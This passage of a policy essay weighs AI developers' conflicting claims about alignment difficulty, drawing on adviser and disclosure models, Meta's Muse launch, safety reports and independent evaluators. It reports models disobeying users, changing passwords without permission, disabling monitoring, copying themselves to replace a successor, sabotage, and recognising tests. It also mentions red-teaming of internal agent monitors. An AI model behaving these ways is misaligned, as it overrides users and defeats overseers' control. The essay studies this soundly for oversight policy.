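If the advisers lean in opposite directions, the decision maker always gains from hearing both unless both are "extremists", which roughly means that each would prefer the decision at his own end of the scale even if the truth lay at the other end. This holds even when neither adviser would have told her anything alone. An opponent of regulation who wants alignment to look easy whatever the facts may well be an extremist, but a safety-focused lab that wants people to believe something near the middle probably isn't. In theory, then, the public could learn something about claim A by listening to both groups.

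The model's assumptions are too strong to hold in practice. In the model, everybody knows exactly how biased each adviser is, but nobody can quantify the bias of Meta or Anthropic. The model's advisers also know the truth. Amodei knows a good deal about how Anthropic's current AI systems behave, and Huang knows a good deal about chips, but neither knows how hard it will be to align a system far more capable than any that exists. Combining their statements therefore can't reveal how hard it will be.

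### When listeners can check the evidence

The theory is much more encouraging when informants can hide evidence but can't fake it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a sophisticated and well-informed listener may learn everything relevant from a single interested party.

For example, three developers might each test how often their agents cheat and find rates of 1%, 5% and 20%. Each can publish its result or stay silent, but can't publish a false one. If all three stay silent, customers will assume that each has an average rate, so the developer with 1% publishes. Customers now know that a silent developer has a rate of 5% or 20%, so the developer with 5% publishes to avoid being mistaken for the worst. Only the developer with 20% is still silent, so customers can infer its rate.

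This works only if customers know that the tests took place and which way the developers lean. Someone who has never heard of the tests can't learn anything from silence about them. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between informants doesn't generally protect a listener who is naive or poorly informed, but it can if the informants' interests are opposed enough, because each will then reveal what the other would like to hide. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the informants reveal everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants people to know it.

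On claim A the two groups come fairly close to meeting this condition. If alignment needs no special effort, Meta and Nvidia would like people to know, and if it does, Anthropic would. So if both groups had relevant, checkable evidence, their rivalry would probably make most of it public.

They don't meet it on claim B. Suppose developers can't solve alignment while they go on building. No builder wants that known, since it would be a reason to stop all of them. Amodei has promised to stop in that case, but Anthropic would still lose almost everything by announcing it. Even builders that compete fiercely can all stay silent about an answer that would hurt them. This limitation is more serious than any single company's bias, because adding more builders to the comparison doesn't fix it.

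Even on claim A, outsiders can check only some of the evidence. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test whether it deceives its users. A closed developer's results on an unreleased model are much harder to check, unless it lets independent evaluators repeat the tests. The disagreement is mostly about future systems, which nobody can test yet, so the results about cheap talk, where listeners can't verify what they're told, are more relevant there.

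Evidence also takes effort to find. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can make sense to give that work to partisans. Suppose a legislature hires one investigator to look for evidence both for and against a law, and rewards her only if her findings persuade it to change its policy. Once she has found good evidence for one side, she has a reason to stop, because good evidence for the other side would cancel it out and leave her without a reward. Two advocates, each rewarded if the decision favors his side, both have a reason to keep looking.

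On this view, it's fine that Anthropic wants to find alignment failures, since somebody has to pay for the search. But the argument also needs the other side to search just as hard, and opponents of regulation mostly haven't. Zuckerberg relied on an argument about markets, and Huang on comparisons with other industries. Casado did appeal to research, but he misdescribed it.

Developers who play down alignment difficulty have the harder claim to prove. A single agent breaking out of its sandbox proves that such failures happen, but no number of tests without a failure can rule them out. If a developer ran 1,000 independent tests and saw no failures, it could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.3%. An agent that did a million tasks a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day. A shortage of experiments showing that alignment is easy is therefore weak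 evidence that alignment is hard.

Public statements by AI developers usually fall between talk without consequences and proof. A company can exaggerate, but it risks embarrassment or a lawsuit, and the risk grows with the size of the exaggeration. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two perfectly informed speakers with opposed interests who face this kind of penalty, and a listener who must choose between two options. The listener sometimes learns the truth. When the speakers recommend different options, she can infer that at least one is misreporting and that the truth lies between their reports. This matches the case in the simple model where the biases are opposite and the truth is between 2 and 6.

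Vaccari also finds that if the two speakers are alike in every relevant way, the listener should follow the one who makes the more extreme claim. A liar has more to lose from an extreme claim, so making one is a sign of confidence. This rule doesn't fit Huang's claim that there is a 0% chance AI will end the world by 2030. He had almost nothing to lose by giving that figure, since nobody would be left to hold him to it if the world did end.

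A more practical result is that increasing the penalty for misreporting by one speaker makes both reveal more. So a law that punished false safety claims by Anthropic alone might also make Meta's claims more informative.

### Motives and the genetic fallacy

A critic could object that attention to motives commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence about molecules, but a rival who rejected the ring structure because it came from one would have been wrong, since chemical evidence supported it.

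The objection is right about some uses of motive. "Huang sells chips, so alignment must be hard" is an example of the fallacy, and so is "Anthropic wants rules, so alignment must be easy". A motive to reassure brings the likelihood ratio of a reassurance down towards 1, where the reassurance is not evidence either way. The ratio falls below 1 only if the speaker is *more* likely to call alignment easy when it is hard than when it is easy. That could happen if, for instance, a company reassured people only when its own tests had alarmed it, but a critic would need evidence of that pattern beyond the motive itself.

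The objection is wrong if it means that motives never matter. A speaker's motives affect how far to trust his word, though not whether the steps of his argument follow. Most listeners can't check those steps. A senator who hears LeCun and Bengio disagree about guardrails and world models may follow the general idea, but she can't tell who is right about the engineering, so she has to take each argument on trust, much like testimony. It is reasonable for her to ask what each of them stands to gain, and then to consult someone who can check the argument.

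She also has to ask the same question about everyone. If she ignores Amodei's warning because of his motives but treats Huang as a neutral witness and gives his reassurance a likelihood ratio of 4, she will end up 80% confident that alignment is easy. If she also discounted Huang's reassurance for his motives, using the earlier figures, she would be 54% confident.

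## Sources that would make a better comparison

A senator who discounts every chief executive's claims equally still learns very little about alignment. She could look instead at what developers do when it costs them money, at embarrassing facts they publish about their own models, and at what people who don't sell AI say. These sources have interests too, but different ones, and she can check some of what they report.

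### Meta's delay of Muse

Muse is an AI agent that operates apps on a person's behalf. Meta had a releasable version by about April 2026, according to one of its vice presidents in The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. The company spent the next few months on safety features and launched Muse on 8 September. Unlike a speech, a delay is costly, so Meta probably wouldn't have waited over a problem it considered imaginary. But a company can also cite safety to explain a delay it needed for another reason, such as the product not being good enough.

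The faults Meta was fixing seem fairly ordinary. When employees tried Muse, it occasionally disobeyed commands or led people to buy things from fraudulent websites. Disobedience is an alignment failure, while the second fault looks more like a failure to recognise scams. Customers would notice and resent both, so Zuckerberg's market argument correctly predicts that Meta would try to fix them. The delay therefore shows that Meta takes visible misbehaviour seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Meta expects more capable systems to hide their misbehaviour or resist correction. Holding back a model because of a fault that no customer would see would be better evidence of that.

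The delay ended after a meeting in August, when an agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, was becoming popular. Three people with knowledge of the meeting told reporters that Zuckerberg feared losing Meta's competitive edge and declared Muse ready despite the risks. Two of them said his top AI executives knew of safety problems in recent tests, including one in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. A Meta spokesperson disputes that Instinct's success prompted the launch.

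If the anonymous account is right, Meta was willing to wait a few months for safety work, but stopped waiting when further delay meant losing the market. That would support Amodei's case for a coordinated slowdown, but a week after the launch Zuckerberg used the delay to argue against one. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. He may still have judged the risk correctly. Muse has since given a user's address to a stranger and read someone's private messages without permission, but The Indian Express describes only a few such problems in an app with 1.8 million daily users.

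### Published alignment research

Research also costs money, so a company's papers might show what it thinks is hard. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers, of which 31 were about making better use of human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, and none were about controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust. A company that expected alignment to fail would have good reason to study how to control such a model, so the lack of papers on this might be a sign of confidence in alignment.

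But the count stops in July 2024 and leaves out unpublished work, and companies have since become more interested in control. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, lists two relevant projects from 2026. Its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

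The count can't be used to compare safety-focused labs with other developers either, because it leaves out Meta, Mistral and Nvidia. Even if it included them, a company might publish many papers because it finds alignment hard, because the research improves its products, or because it wants to attract researchers. Papers on topics with no obvious commercial use would be the most revealing.

### What Meta admitted about Muse Spark

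The best documented statement against interest by a developer opposing regulation is Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026. It covers Meta's tests of Muse Spark, the model that allowed the company to run its agent on its own technology. One test, called Agentic Misalignment, places a model in the role of an agent and measures how often it does something harmful to achieve its goal or to avoid being replaced. Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time, while two rival models never did.

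| Test | Better score | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment) | Lower | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | Higher | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Cheating on tasks (ImpossibleBench) | Lower | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 11.8 |

Muse Spark also tried to switch off its monitoring at what Meta calls "significant rates" when it had a reason to and knew where the settings were. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's plans and strongly urged it to achieve that goal, the model often copied itself to another server and replaced its intended successor. Meta also concedes that researchers still don't know in what circumstances models develop misaligned goals that nobody gave them.

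Apollo found that Muse Spark detected that it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently outside tests. Meta investigated and found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which influenced the decision to release it.

Meta rated the risk of losing control of Muse Spark as "moderate or lower", partly because the model wasn't skilled enough to do much with these tendencies and the scenarios were artificial. It also pointed out that Muse Spark couldn't act as an agent in Meta's chat product. That reassurance no longer covered all of Meta's products once the company launched an agent in September, although newer versions of the model, such as the one in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, may behave better.

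Some of this candour may have been involuntary, since laws such as SB 53 require such reports. Publishing bad results also makes the good ones more believable. But Meta had little to gain from publishing a table in which its competitors scored zero, and an admission like this should persuade a listener more than another reassurance would. It is also better evidence than Wang's warnings because other people can repeat the test.

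At face value, the first row supports both of the claims that people conflate. Whatever effort Meta and Google made did not remove the harmful behaviour, which suggests that alignment needs special effort. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently removed it while they continued building, as we would expect if claim B is true. Either company's score of zero could be misleading if its model recognised a well-known test. Muse Spark did better than Anthropic's Claude on the other two rows, which is a reason not to treat a safety mission as a guarantee.

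### Academics

University researchers don't usually sell AI models, but many have ties to companies that do. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined an article by seventeen researchers who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. They found that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies, and that the article did not disclose those ties. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai.

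A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the article reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues don't think this is enough, because readers still can't tell who has a stake in which company. They are right about disclosure, but they identified no such ties for the other twelve authors, who also signed the article, so business interests can't fully explain its argument. The article also didn't claim that alignment was easy. Casper and colleagues have a position of their own, since they want governments to require companies to produce more evidence about risk.

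The problem goes well beyond one article. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that a large majority of computer science academics had worked for a big technology company or received money from one. It is unclear which way this biases their views on alignment, because the donors disagree about it. Academics who study alignment may also win grants more easily if funders think alignment is hard.

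Academics may be more useful for the tests they write than for their opinions, because a professor's shares or grants matter much less once anyone can inspect the test and run it again. Before releasing Muse Spark, Meta used PropensityBench to test how the model behaved under simulated pressure. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) describes PropensityBench as a university-led project. But academics usually can't run tests on unreleased models unless the developer gives them access.

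### The dispute over METR

Six researchers from METR, an outside evaluator, now have laptops, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR can tell the public if it thinks a removal was unjustified.

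El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that David Sacks has questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its main funders are linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, makes a more specific accusation in a post that Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered without verifying. He traces METR's support to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz put Anthropic shares, possibly worth over $7 billion, into a non-profit. Bass claims the shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two charitable organisations that support METR. If so, METR's backers have more money to give when Anthropic does well.

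Moskovitz answered that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. That addresses his own wealth but not the foundation's. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares did not go to his organisation. METR names neither organisation among its funders, though its list is incomplete. It names the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute.

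METR says it has taken no money from AI companies, but it makes significant use of their models free of charge. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. This rule seems fairly new, because METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in a post that it was open to donations from some of these employees. In the same post she described METR as "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

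METR's published work gives some indication of whether it favours Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. It thought a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, and it objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A captured evaluator would probably have ignored the missing answer. But one critical review can't rule out a subtler bias, such as being alarming about AI in general and slightly generous about Anthropic.

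METR describes pressure from all the companies it works with. In early 2026 it examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it hard to shut down. Each company could leave the project without the public knowing and remove non-public information about itself. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

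METR has reason to be polite to every developer that gives it access, including Meta. On claim A it has the opposite incentive, because it exists thanks to founders and donors who think humanity could lose control of AI. Sacks is right that METR isn't neutral, but he has shown shared friends and funders, not a slanted result. METR's evidence can establish how particular models behave under particular conditions, but its broader worries deserve the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

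Hindustan Times interprets Zuckerberg's call for a more diverse group of evaluators as a challenge to Anthropic's approach. The proposal suits Meta, but it is still sensible, because several evaluators with different funders are less likely to share a bias. However, if developers choose among many evaluators, they can pick a lenient one, and evaluators who want work will know that. Zuckerberg doesn't discuss this risk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled who should pay for the evaluations. Talking to evaluators may also be risky for staff. Two of three employees whom OpenAI recently fired believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

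A government evaluator doesn't depend on developers or donors for its budget, though ministers may want AI investment as well as safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Anthropic's models would carry on with sabotage. Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to have this problem. These results don't fit well with the view that alignment is steadily improving or steadily getting worse. The institute warns that it tested only a limited number of scenarios.

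### Forecasters who lose points for being wrong

Some forecasters make predictions that other people later score, so they have a direct reason to be accurate. A common method is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast according to its distance from what happened:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she privately thinks an event is 70% likely and says 70%, she expects an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% to sound confident, her expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. She expects the lowest penalty when she says what she believes.

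The method needs questions with clear answers, and "Is alignment hard?" doesn't have one. A better question would be "When an independent evaluator runs Agentic Misalignment on Meta's next flagship model before the end of 2027, will the harmful-action rate be below 10%?" Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that estimating the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI isn't meaningful, because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Their objection is much weaker for this question, since forecasters can start from the four rates that Meta published.

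Getting a clear answer means getting a narrow one. Meta might lower the rate by training its model on similar scenarios without making it safer elsewhere. Scoring is also of little use for forecasts about superintelligence, because a forecaster who is wrong won't be penalized for many years, if ever. Scored forecasters would therefore be a good check on what developers say about their next models, but only an indirect one on their claims about the distant future.

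### Asking every developer the same question

Meta's table already puts the same tests to models from both kinds of developer. But Meta ran the tests on its rivals' models itself. In its tests of resistance to abuse, it concedes that it may have compared its own bare model with competitors' models that had extra filters built in. A fairer comparison would ask Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Nvidia one narrow question: how often will your model break a stated limit in a test that someone else runs? It could work like this:

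1. The developers agree on a limit, such as "never change a password unless the user asks". Computer logs would show whether an agent had broken it, so nobody would have to guess what the agent intended.
2. Each developer predicts the rate for its own model and for the others, and the organisers publish the predictions before testing starts. Independent forecasters answer the same questions.
3. Two evaluators, one nominated by each side, write the scenarios and keep them secret.
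4. Every model gets the same tools, instructions and number of attempts.
5. The evaluators publish every result, say how often each model seemed to recognise the test, and name any developer that withdrew.

The third step is already feasible. Google DeepMind researchers wrote of a recent pilot with an outside evaluator that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The fifth may be harder. METR avoided comparing companies partly because it needs good relations with them, so a government institute might be better placed to publish a ranking. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 won't produce a ranking, because they check whether each company complies with the law.

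Suppose each model gets 2,000 attempts and the results are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Predicted for its own model | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused lab | 8% | 5% | +3 points |
| Developer opposing regulation | 1% | 6% | −5 points |

With that many independent attempts, chance would shift the measured rates by only about one percentage point either way. Outsiders could then see which company's forecast was further from the truth. One error could be an honest mistake, but an honest forecaster should miss in both directions over time. If a company kept erring in the direction that suited it, self-interest would become the more likely explanation.

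A company that knew its predictions would be scored might predict carefully but let its chief executive speak less carefully on television. That discrepancy would also be useful evidence. If he called misbehaviour a solved problem in the same month that his researchers predicted a 6% failure rate, comparing the two statements would show, without a leaked memo, that he was playing down the difficulty.

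The test would still have weaknesses. Models that recognise the test might behave unusually well. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that many safety tests mostly measure a model's general capability, so the evaluators would have to check that stronger models weren't scoring better just because they understood the instructions. A low rate today also wouldn't show that alignment will stay manageable in much more capable systems. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would at least show whether the rate was falling or rising, and whether developers that oppose regulation had predicted the change as accurately as labs that want more regulation.
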